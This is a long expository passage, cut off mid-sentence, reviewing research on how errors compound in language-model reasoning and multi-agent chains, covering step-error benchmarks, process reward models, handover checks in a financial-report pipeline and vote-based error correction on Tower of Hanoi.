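Error need not grow quadratically with the number of steps, even if the learner isn't trained on states it reached itself. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models, which penalises giving the correct token a low probability. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner uses one set of parameters for all steps, and that it can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Under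 these assumptions, and for a given amount of training data, their bound on error grows only linearly with the number of steps. If the total penalty for mistakes has a fixed limit, as when only the final answer counts, the bound doesn't grow at all.

Errors can compound again when the network cannot represent the behaviour it has to learn. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in this case, the gap between the trained model and the best available one can grow with the length of the text. No training objective that adds up a loss for each token avoids this entirely, even if the training includes states the model reached itself. A model that has to do too much arithmetic between two written values may be an example, and training on more of its own mistakes would not remove that limit.

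Robots that learn by imitation often carry out several movements before they look at the camera image again. The usual explanation for why this helps is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026), Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues compared this explanation with another, missing information, which they suspected was the main problem. A human demonstrator remembers what happened earlier, while the robot typically sees only the last one or two images. If the demonstrator pauses, for example, the robot cannot tell how long it has already waited.

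One test of this used a simulated robot that had to screw a leg into a table. When the demonstrations depended only on what the robot could see, it did best by looking again after every movement. When they included hidden plans and delays, it did better by making several movements before looking again. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best number of movements between looks only slightly. Three rounds of training on corrections of the robot's own failures, a variant of DAgger, also had little effect on this number, although they fixed many basic mistakes. Compounding errors had a large influence only with 100 demonstrations. In further tests on several tasks, robots that could see enough earlier images did best, or nearly so, when they looked again after every movement.

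Zeng and colleagues compared the two causes directly on only one task, and language models usually have the whole calculation in their context. But the study shows why a bound on compounding errors cannot identify the cause of a failure. A model that does worse on longer calculations may be carrying one error forward, making new errors because of it, or lacking information or capacity that it needs even after correct steps. To show that exposure bias is responsible, researchers would have to find that the model's step accuracy falls after its own errors, and that training on steps that follow such errors restores it.

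## Finding the first wrong step in a solution

To correct an error or train a model on it, someone first has to find where the solution went wrong. People can do this, but slowly, so researchers want language models to do it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this ability that many later papers use. The test contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, most of them at competition level. For each solution, a model must identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct.

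Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, so the errors arose naturally. At least three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics checked each solution against the reference answer. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined, and the solution stayed in the test only if three experts gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts did not agree, so the test leaves out many of the errors that are hardest to locate.

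### Why the first error matters

In one solution, a model has to find the whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° equals cos 568°. It correctly subtracts a full turn of 360° to get 208°. It then claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), which is false because the sign changes, and replaces 208° with −28°. The next step correctly rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°, which points to 28 instead of the correct answer, 152.

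The last rewriting is valid but builds on an earlier error, so experts could reasonably label it correct or incorrect. ProcessBench avoids this problem by labelling only the first error. As a result, its labels don't show whether a solution contains new mistakes later.

Benchmarks that label every step need a rule for steps that follow from an earlier mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, calls a step *locally valid* if it follows from the text just before it and adds no new mistake. Annotators mark such a step correct if it only restates the situation, but wrong if it treats an earlier error as fact and draws a further conclusion from it. They then give the wrong step the same error type as the original mistake. If a model reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording and later picks an answer because of the bark, both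 steps are labelled as errors about whether a sound exists, not errors of logic.

Under this rule, "38 + 15 = 53" would be wrong if 38 should have been 36, even though the addition is right. A mistaken aside would count as correct if no later step used it. *Step accuracy* in the running-sum experiment instead gave credit for correct additions to a wrong total. The share of wrong steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the labelling rule. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on AI agents that use tools, reports accuracy on the first error separately because error propagation affects it less.

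### Scores from 2024 to 2026

A model could do well on correct solutions by never reporting an error. ProcessBench therefore combines two accuracies. *E* is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and *C* is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean, called F1:

F1 = 2 × *E* × *C* / (*E* + *C*).

Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted all the correct grade-school solutions but located only 15.5% of the errors. The ordinary average of these two rates is about 58%, but the F1 score is 26.8%.

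The table gives average F1 scores over the four problem sets. A *process reward model* is trained specifically to judge steps, and the others are general models told to look for the error.

| Model | Year | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 2024 | process reward model | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | general | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 2024 | general, thinking | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | general, thinking | 87.9 |
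| GenPRM-7B | 2025 | process reward model | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | process reward model | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | general, thinking | 81.0 |
| GPRM-14B | 2026 | process reward model | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | general, thinking | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 | general, thinking | 84.4 |

The figures for GPT-5.5, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest process reward model come from *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Process reward models have improved much since 2024, but o1-mini's original score is still the highest in the table. o1-mini is probably not better at this than GPT-5.5. The scores come from separate tests, possibly with different instructions, and some of the expert labels may be wrong, so differences of a few points near the top are not reliable. The table does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

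Thinking helps models find the first wrong step, just as it helps them solve problems. It raised GPT-5.5's score from 72.7 to 80.1 and the small Qwen3-4B's from 54.1 to 73.6.

All the models do worse outside mathematics. On 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic, Sun and colleagues measured an average F1 of 64.4 for Gemini and 37.4 for the best process reward model. The decisive mistake is also hard to find in failed runs by AI agents. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found it in 45% of them, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed it about half the time.

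### How process reward models score a step

An *outcome reward model* scores only the final answer. This is enough for choosing between answers, but it can reward solutions with wrong steps. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the grade-school solutions with a correct answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets. The experts also counted gaps in a proof as errors, so the share of solutions with a wrong number may be lower.

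A process reward model scores each step separately. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a common design, in which software inserts a marker after every step and the model gives the probability that the answer to "is this correct?" is yes. The first step whose probability falls below a threshold is marked as the first error. For example, if four steps score 0.97, 0.93, 0.31 and 0.58, and the threshold is 0.5, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the third step is marked.

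A score of 0.8 can come from good evidence or from a guess. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* therefore has the model estimate a second number, κ, which is higher when the score *m* is more reliable. The adjusted score is

*m* − 0.5 × √(*m* × (1 − *m*) / (κ + 1)).

When *m* is 0.8, this gives 0.75 if κ is 15 and 0.70 if κ is 3. Doubtful steps are then more likely to fall below the threshold, so the model misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms.

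The hard part is getting training labels. People labelled each step in PRM800K, a large collection of solutions to competition problems. The model Math-Shepherd uses a method that takes less human work, in which a language model continues from a step many times and the label depends on how often it reaches the right answer.

This estimate is misleading because a model can recover from a wrong step. If a model writes "3 × 8 = 22" and eight of ten continuations still end correctly, the false step gets a score of 0.8. A correct step early in a hard problem may score much lower because the model usually fails later. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on which model writes the continuations. In their test, Math-Shepherd scored 31.5, compared with 56.5 for their own model trained on human labels, although the two also started from different base models. *Unsupervised Process Reward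 Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no step labels and reports F1 scores 8 to 14 points above those of a language model instructed to act as a judge.

Some newer process reward models write an analysis before they give a verdict. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model read the steps after the one it is judging. Without the later steps, the model located the first error in 49.2% of cases, picked a different step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With them, it picked a different step in only 15.7%. Long solutions often contain detours that look like mistakes until a later step uses them.

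This is a drawback if the aim is to stop a cascade early, because the software can't judge a step in an unfinished solution until the solver has produced a complete version. GPRM also uses its own verdicts on earlier steps as input. Zhang and colleagues found that this made its judgments more consistent. However, one wrong verdict could lead to wrong verdicts on later steps, which would be a cascade in the verifier.

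### Checking each step against its premises

Most steps use only a few earlier results. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define a step's *premises* as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model lists the premises of each step, which turns the solution into a dependency graph.
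2. The model checks the arithmetic of each step by itself and its logic against the premises alone. A step that fails is a *native error*, their term for a local error.
3. A program follows the graph and marks every valid step that rests on a wrong one as an *accumulation error*, or propagated error.

A café sells 14 coffees at \$3 and 6 cakes at \$4, spends \$20 on ingredients and divides the profit between two owners. A model calculating each owner's share makes its only mistake in the first line.

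| Step | Model's working | Correct value | Premises | Valid given its premises? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 × 3 = 44 | 42 | question | no | local error |
| 2 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 | question | yes | correct |
| 3 | 44 + 24 = 68 | 66 | steps 1 and 2 | yes | propagated error |
| 4 | 68 − 20 = 48 | 46 | step 3 | yes | propagated error |
| 5 | 48 / 2 = 24 | 23 | step 4 | yes | propagated error |

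Step 2 comes after the mistake but does not depend on it, so it stays correct. Steps 4 and 5 do not use step 1 directly, so the program reaches them only if it also treats propagated errors as wrong premises. Once someone corrects the 44, the model has to recompute steps 3 to 5 but can keep step 2.

If step 3 were "44 + 24 = 67", it would fail its own check and count as a second local error. Unlike Dziri and colleagues' four node classes, this method can therefore count new mistakes made on wrong inputs, which is necessary for studying self-conditioning. It is less accurate for lucky recoveries. If the model wrote "44 + 24 = 66", the total would be right again, but the graph would still mark steps 4 and 5 as wrong because step 3 is a faulty addition.

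Mukherjee and colleagues compared this method with asking the model to classify each step given the whole solution so far. The table shows how many steps of each kind the models classified correctly in solutions with wrong answers to grade-school problems.

| Kind of step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, premises | GPT-4o, whole text | GPT-4o, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
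| local error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| propagated error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The largest gain is in propagated errors, probably because the model no longer has to recognise them. It checks the addition in step 3 and finds it valid, and the graph then marks the step as wrong because it depends on an earlier error. The weakness is that misjudging an early step also affects the verdicts on later ones. If the model accepts "14 × 3 = 44", all five steps pass, and if it wrongly rejects a correct early step, every step that depends on it fails too.

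The sample had only 50 naturally wrong solutions from each problem set, and another language model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 items by hand and disagreed with five of the error labels. As in the recovery experiments, the models did better on planted errors than on natural ones.

### An interactive tool for tracing errors

A thinking model's chain of thought can run to hundreds of sentences, too many for a person to check one by one. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that displays the chain as a diagram. It splits the text into sentences, discards those that make no checkable claim, and links the rest to their premises using the method of Mukherjee and colleagues. It then looks up factual claims on the web. For logical claims, a language model translates each claim and its premises into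 formulas, and the program Z3 tests whether the claim follows from them.

The diagram shows the steps along a line, with wrong steps in red and red arcs from each error to the steps it affects. Clicking on a wrong step shows its premises or the evidence against it. A mathematics student used the tool to examine a 97-step solution to a digit puzzle. She started from the final answer, which the tool had marked as dependent on an error, and followed the red arcs back to a subtraction. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands, but it never reduced the thousands digit. This mistake led to impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and the model repeatedly went back to adjust other digits.

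Chen and colleagues tested the automatic part on 13 solutions with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80% of the errors on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a standard instruction. Only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong, compared with 43% for GPT-5. One reason is that Z3 rejects a conclusion if the text leaves out even an obvious assumption. The researchers accept the extra false alarms because people can dismiss them more easily than they can find hidden errors. The 16 people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. All of them used the tool, so the ratings do not show how much it helped compared with plain text.

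### Detecting errors inside the network

The methods described so far use the text a model has written. A signal inside the network could in principle reveal an error as the model makes it, before any later step uses the wrong value. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in the outputs of attention heads.

They had a model solve each problem several times and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each head, they calculated its average output over the correct solutions and over the wrong ones, and took the difference. From these differences they extracted a few main directions, which form the rows of a matrix *B*. If *a* is the head's output at the current token and *μ* is its average output in correct solutions, the error score is

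*d* = ‖*B*(*a* − *μ*)‖².

A high score means the output has moved far from its usual position along the directions that separate wrong solutions from right ones. When the score exceeds a threshold, the software removes some or all of that movement before the model continues.

The software scores every token, but this does not establish that it detects an error when it occurs. The only labels were right and wrong final answers, so every token of a failed solution counted as an example of error, including those in the correct steps before the mistake. To test detection, Li and colleagues used the highest score in each complete solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. A few heads did clearly better than chance, but the study did not compare the scores with the positions of known errors. The signal could therefore be a response to the mistake, to a general uncertainty that begins much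 earlier, or to the confusion that follows.

The correction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 47.8% to 53.0% on 500 competition problems and from 86.0% to 86.7% on grade-school problems. The gain on competition problems is less certain than it looks because the researchers tried several settings on the same 500 problems, and the weaker ones reached only 49.2% to 50.2%. Even a real gain would not prove that the corrections came when the error occurred.

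Other studies of internal activity give mixed evidence. Ye and colleagues' software detected bad steps while the model was writing, but these were bad plans rather than wrong numbers. Agarwal and colleagues found no separate signal for mistakes in the layers that produced wrong signs. A convincing test would use solutions with a known first error and check whether the score rises at that token but stays low on the correct steps before it and on equally hard steps that the model gets right.

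### Missed errors, false alarms and shared mistakes

Models that check solutions fail in different ways. Sun and colleagues measured how often a model missed the first error in a flawed solution and how often it marked an earlier, correct step as wrong. The table covers the roughly 150 solutions to their science and logic problems in which the first error was a miscalculation. The general models were not in thinking mode.

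| Model | Blamed an earlier, correct step | Missed the error | Located it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 20.9% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.5% | 43.2% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25.7% | 28.4% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% | 18.9% | 49.3% |

Across all error types, the four best process reward models missed 53% of errors on average and the four best general models missed 27%, though general models raised somewhat more false alarms. General models missed miscalculations more often than any other type of error, so arithmetic is a weak point for them in checking solutions as well as in solving problems.

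False alarms matter most in long calculations, where nearly all the steps are correct. Suppose a solver makes an error in 1% of its steps, and a verifier catches 80% of the errors but also flags 2% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, the verifier catches 80 of the 100 errors and flags 198 correct steps, so about 71% of its warnings are false. By the *pⁿ* rule, a flawless 100-step calculation would pass without a warning only about 13% of the time. If the solver has to redo every flagged step, each false alarm adds work and may lead it to replace a right value with a wrong one.

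A verifier may also share the solver's mistakes, especially if it is the same model. Zhao and colleagues had six models check their own solutions and each other's. Four of the six, including the two best judges, did worse on their own solutions. The researchers call this "self-blindness" and suggest that a model accepts the same false assumptions when it checks a solution as when it writes one.

Another possible explanation is that stronger models make subtler errors, which any judge would find hard to detect. This would also make a model do worse at judging its own solutions than weaker models' solutions. Having all six models judge the same solutions could separate the two explanations by showing whether the model that wrote them does unusually badly. A calculator can check a line such as "14 × 3 = 44" without sharing the model's biases, but it cannot check whether 14 and 3 were the right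 numbers to multiply.

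## How a wrong figure passes through a four-agent financial report

Developers often divide a long task among several *agents*, language models with separate instructions that pass their output from one to the next. An agent late in the chain may receive a number without the document it came from. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted false figures near the start of a four-agent chain that writes financial reports, and measured how far along the chain those figures spread.

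- The **Researcher** copies figures from the reports that companies file with the US financial regulator.
- The **Analyst** calculates yearly changes and ratios, using only the Researcher's text.
- The **Writer** turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words.
- The **Reviewer** checks whether the report is consistent with itself and has no source documents.

The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real company filings with answers from experts. Ten had no numbers to alter, which left 140. After the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three numbers in its text for each question, 346 in total. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

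### One figure in four forms

The paper's example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spent making what it sold. The true figure is \$63.1 billion, and the false one is \$71.2 billion.

| Agent | What it writes | What follows from the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | costs were \$71.2 billion | costs were \$63.1 billion |
| Analyst | costs rose 8.3% in a year | costs fell about 4% |
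| Writer | Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" because of supply chain disruptions | there was no rise to explain |
| Reviewer | the analysis is well structured and the reasoning sound | the conclusion is false |

The paper doesn't give the 4%, but it can be calculated from the other numbers. If costs rose 8.3% to \$71.2 billion, they were about \$65.7 billion the year before, and \$63.1 billion is 4% less than that. The Analyst's 8.3% is a propagated error. The Writer's claim about supply chain disruptions is a new one made to fit the wrong figure, like the factors GPT-4 invented for prime numbers.

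A checker can verify the Researcher's number by looking it up in the filing. The 8.3% isn't in the filing, so the checker has to know which two figures it came from and redo the calculation. The Writer's conclusion, "headwinds", could rest on many different figures, and the filing has no entry to compare it with.

Singh and Pawar describe this loss as nearly irreversible, and it is for an agent that has only the previous agent's text. But a checker with the filing and a record of which figures support each sentence could still recalculate everything, and in the example the Writer's sentence repeats the \$71.2 billion. The experiment did not include handovers that keep such a record, such as labelled fields with a link to the source.

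### How often the checkers noticed

Two checkers examined the text after each stage. GPT-4o acted as a financial auditor and had to find suspicious claims without seeing any source. A simple matching program compared the numbers with the FinanceBench answers, their supporting passages and the Researcher's unaltered text.

| Text examined | GPT-4o | Matching program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
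| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

At the last stage, neither checker flagged 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7%). Most of the decline in detection came when the Analyst and the Writer reworked the text, while the Reviewer changed little. About 71% of the false figures remained detectable at all four stages.

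The difficulty of matching a conclusion to a source can explain the program's decline, but not GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o had no source and could only judge whether a number looked plausible. The Writer may also have left out some of the 82, and a checker cannot flag a number that isn't in the text. In a later run without any checks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as all four agents, about 39% of the false figures were missing from the final report. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, and an auditor that flags nearly everything would score very well on this test.

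Singh and Pawar tried four other models as auditors, but only on the Researcher's text. Llama 3 70B caught 51% of the false figures and Qwen3.5-397B caught 87%. All the models detected altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts, because a false amount, such as costs of \$71.2 billion for Boeing, can be quite believable. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen would catch only 60% to 65% at the last stage, assuming that its detection rate would fall about as much as GPT-4o's did.

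### Checks at every handover or only at the end

The main comparison used the Gemini agents and a matching program that accepted differences of up to 2%. In one version, the program ran after the Reviewer. In another, it ran at each of the three handovers, marked the figures it rejected and added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct ones.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handover |
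|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rating for internal consistency (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Checking at each handover left 42.2 percentage points fewer false figures than checking at the end. Singh and Pawar say their design varied only the timing of the checks, and they conclude that when a system checks matters more than whether it checks. But the design also varied what happened after a check. No agent ran after the final check, so the program could detect a false figure but no agent was left to correct it. The 2.3-point difference between the final check and no check is therefore probably chance.

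A fairer comparison would send the finished report back to the Writer with a list of rejected figures. This could work fairly well, since the matching program in the first experiment still caught 67% of the false figures at the last stage. Early checks would still have an advantage, because the Analyst would calculate with the right figure from the start and nobody would have to rewrite the conclusions.

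The survival measure also seems to cover only the planted number, so a report that dropped the \$71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise would count as free of the error.

The consistency rating was lower partly because, in 87 of the 266 cases that the handover checks caught, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The model that rated the reports also had no sources, so it could not give credit for accuracy.

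### Why the escape probabilities don't multiply

Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a *Markov process*, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A false figure starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived value and then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. The *escape probability* at each handover is the share of false figures that the check misses.

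| Handover | Caught | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to Writer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% |

The model multiplies these to predict how many false figures survive all three checks:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%.

The paper compares this prediction with the 16.2% of false figures that remained in the final report, and attributes the gap to rounding and number formats such as "\$71.2 billion" and "71.2B". The prediction does not apply to the 23.7% from the first experiment, which had different agents and no checks at the handovers.

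A closer comparison is with the share that none of the three checks caught. The paper reports that at least one check caught 76.9%, so 23.1% got past all of them, more than twice the prediction. (Fewer than that remained in the final report, presumably because the agents dropped some figures on their own.)

Multiplying the escape probabilities would be valid if each were measured only on the figures that the earlier checks had missed. The published rates instead appear to be shares of all 346 figures, which is consistent with their margins of error. The first check missed about 85 figures, and 80 of those also got past the other two checks, so the later checks caught only about 6% of what the first one missed. The misses are strongly correlated, perhaps because a number in a form that the program cannot match stays in that form from one check to the next.

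Checking a narrative is also easier than the 89.3% escape probability suggests. Only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text when the Writer had finished, so the last check could not have caught many. If it flagged only figures that were still there, it caught about 43% of them, compared with 78% for the first check and 74% for the second, calculated the same way. Detection gets worse towards the end, but much less steeply than the escape probabilities rise.

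The paper's advice to put the first check right after the Researcher fits these results, since that check alone caught 98% of the errors that all three checks caught together. But all the errors were planted just before it, which gave it an unusually good chance of catching them. It would miss any error the Analyst made later.

The model uses the same multiplication to predict that 8% to 12% of false figures would survive a chain of six agents with checks, but Singh and Pawar did not run such a chain.

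### When the checks themselves are wrong

The handover checks intervened 266 times and rejected a correct figure only once. But they had reliable reference values to compare with, which are not always available. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a commercial system from her own company that checks handovers against written rules, such as the largest discount a contract allows. The tests covered six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each. In one, an insurance payment of €810 had become €1,310, and the system stopped it before the payment stage.

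The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six workflows, but in three of them the scoring treated any early stop as a success. Elina reviewed all 94 stops by hand and found that 58 had prevented a real error and 35 were false alarms. In four of the false alarms, the agents had correctly refused a claim, but the system expected a payment. If a false alarm counts as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with the checks than without them.

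### Whether later agents correct errors

A chain of agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three models answered the same question in turn, on topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers gave every answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on how well its claims matched reference facts and on a language model's judgment.

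In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected the false claim in 35.2% of cases, partly improved it in 19.4%, kept it in 21.3%, deleted it in 11.4%, and made the error worse in only 7.3%.

Part of the improvement comes from the order of the models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first and Llama 3 70B third, because their average scores are identical to the averages for those positions. GPT-5.3 may produce more unsupported claims than Llama. But in a separate test with six different orders, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last, compared with about 0.418 when it went first, so reading earlier answers does seem to help.

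Whether the chain reduces errors overall depends on the measure, since an answer can lose true claims along with false ones. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines error amplification as a team's error rate divided by that of a single agent, so a value above 1 means the team adds errors. The hallucination scores of Jamshidi and colleagues give a ratio of 0.272 / 0.417, or about 0.65. But factual accuracy was 0.769 for the three-agent chain and 0.792 for a single agent. With one minus accuracy as the error rate, the ratio is 0.231 / 0.208, or about 1.11.

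The models in this experiment could correct errors much more easily than the financial agents could. They could reread the question and had probably learned a good deal about photosynthesis in training, whereas the Writer in the financial chain had no way to look up Boeing's costs. Jamshidi and colleagues list planted errors and chains of five and seven agents in their design, but report no results for them.

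### Inherited errors in long data analyses

A single agent can pass errors on to itself if it works on the same data for a long time. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 data analysis projects with about 33 requests each. The agent writes and runs code, and its variables and tables remain available for the next request. A user might define active customers as those with at least 10 visits, later raise the minimum to 20, and then ask for a result under the original definition.

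The researchers use the term *cascade error* for an error that passes from one request to a later one. For example, a wrong customer table in the second request can make the result of the tenth wrong, even if all the code for the tenth is correct.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 48.45%. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of a project. Errors in handling earlier work accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. Cascade errors were the largest group of these, which also included forgetting earlier information and using the wrong version of a definition. The AI coding agent Codex classified 3,207 wrong answers by error type. People who classified 200 of them without seeing its labels agreed with it 81.5% of the time.

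Inherited errors probably explain only part of the fall in accuracy, because some kinds of request are harder in themselves. The five models averaged 44% accuracy on requests that introduce something new and 22% on requests that return to an earlier version of the analysis. The agents also took fewer steps per request as a project went on, which may have given them fewer chances to notice old mistakes.

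Xu and colleagues tested whether a fresh start helps by deleting GPT-5.4's variables and tables once during each project while keeping the conversation. Accuracy on the remaining requests rose slightly in projects where it had been low or middling without the reset, and fell substantially where it had been high. They suggest that the reset clears away wrong results in the first case and useful ones in the second. But chance could produce the same pattern, because they sorted the projects by how well one run had gone, and a run that went badly through bad luck will usually go better the next time, with or without a reset. Repeating the projects without a reset would show how much of the change the reset caused.

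### Planted errors and natural ones

A program planted the errors in the financial reports, unlike those in the data analysis projects, which the agents made themselves. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that researchers plant errors because natural ones are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label. Researchers also know where a planted error is and what the correct value should be, so they can follow the error from one agent to the next.

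Detection results from one test may not carry over to another. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detection score depends on both the detector and the test, and that it matters whether the errors arose naturally, arose under conditions that researchers arranged, or were constructed. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) gives an extreme example. A detector that compares the meaning of an answer with its source raised no false alarms when the false answers came from other questions, but it flagged every correct answer as false on a test with subtler errors from ChatGPT. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in arithmetic.

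In the financial experiment, a program changes a number by 15% to 40%, so the result will rarely match anything in the filing. A model that misreads a filing may instead copy the figure for the wrong year or from the wrong line. That figure does appear in the filing, so a program that only looks for a match could accept it. The matching program in the first experiment also had the Researcher's text from before the alteration, but there is no correct earlier text when the Researcher makes the mistake.

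Natural errors may also come in groups. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests error detection in mathematical models of planning problems, notes that one natural output can contain several errors that affect each other, while its planted tests contain one error at a time. Singh and Pawar also did not test changes below 5%, and their handover checks, which have a tolerance of 2%, would always miss a 1% error.

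## Voting on every step in Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping

In the financial chain, most of the false figures that got past the first check also got past the later ones. Another way to stop errors from spreading is to repeat each step several times and pass on only the answer that wins a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its system, MAKER, completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

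Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, where a model wrote out the whole solution by itself, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more.

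### One move per call

In MAKER, each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model writes the next move and the new position, and a program copies both into the prompt for the next call. The model never reads its earlier reasoning, which limits self-conditioning, but a wrong position would still carry over into every later call.

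To prevent that, the software samples several replies for each step and stops when one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

The software also discards suspicious replies before counting votes, rejecting any that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The format rules require each of the disks 1 to 20 to appear exactly once, so the software also rejects positions in which the model has lost or duplicated a disk.

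One overlong reply shows why length is a useful warning sign. Disk 1 was on top of disk 2, but the model treated disk 2 as free to move. It then found three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one. It rechecked the rules, considered whether it had misread the stacks, and kept repeating itself until it reached the sample's 2,048-token limit. The error cascaded within a single reply, so discarding that reply loses only the text for one move.

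Meyerson and colleagues supplied much of the solution in advance. They divided the task into steps, decided what information to pass on and put the strategy in every prompt. The strategy was to move disk 1 one peg clockwise unless it had just moved, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model had to apply this rule and update the position correctly. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the result in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as "flawless execution of a known plan".

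### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, and all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. Voting ends when one of the two answers is *k* votes ahead. If the right answer wins after *j* wrong votes, it has received *j* + *k* votes, and the probability of that exact sequence is

*p*ʲ⁺ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ʲ.

Replacing every right vote in the sequence with a wrong one, and every wrong vote with a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The original sequence is (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely, whatever *j* is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the right answer's total chance of winning is also (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ times the wrong answer's. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

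P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

If all *s* steps are equally difficult and their errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

(1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with *p* at 0.99.

| Required lead, *k* | Wrong decisions | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
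| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Raising *k* by one makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long at the same reliability. This is why *k* grows only with the logarithm of *s*. For a small acceptable chance of failure *δ*, the required lead is roughly

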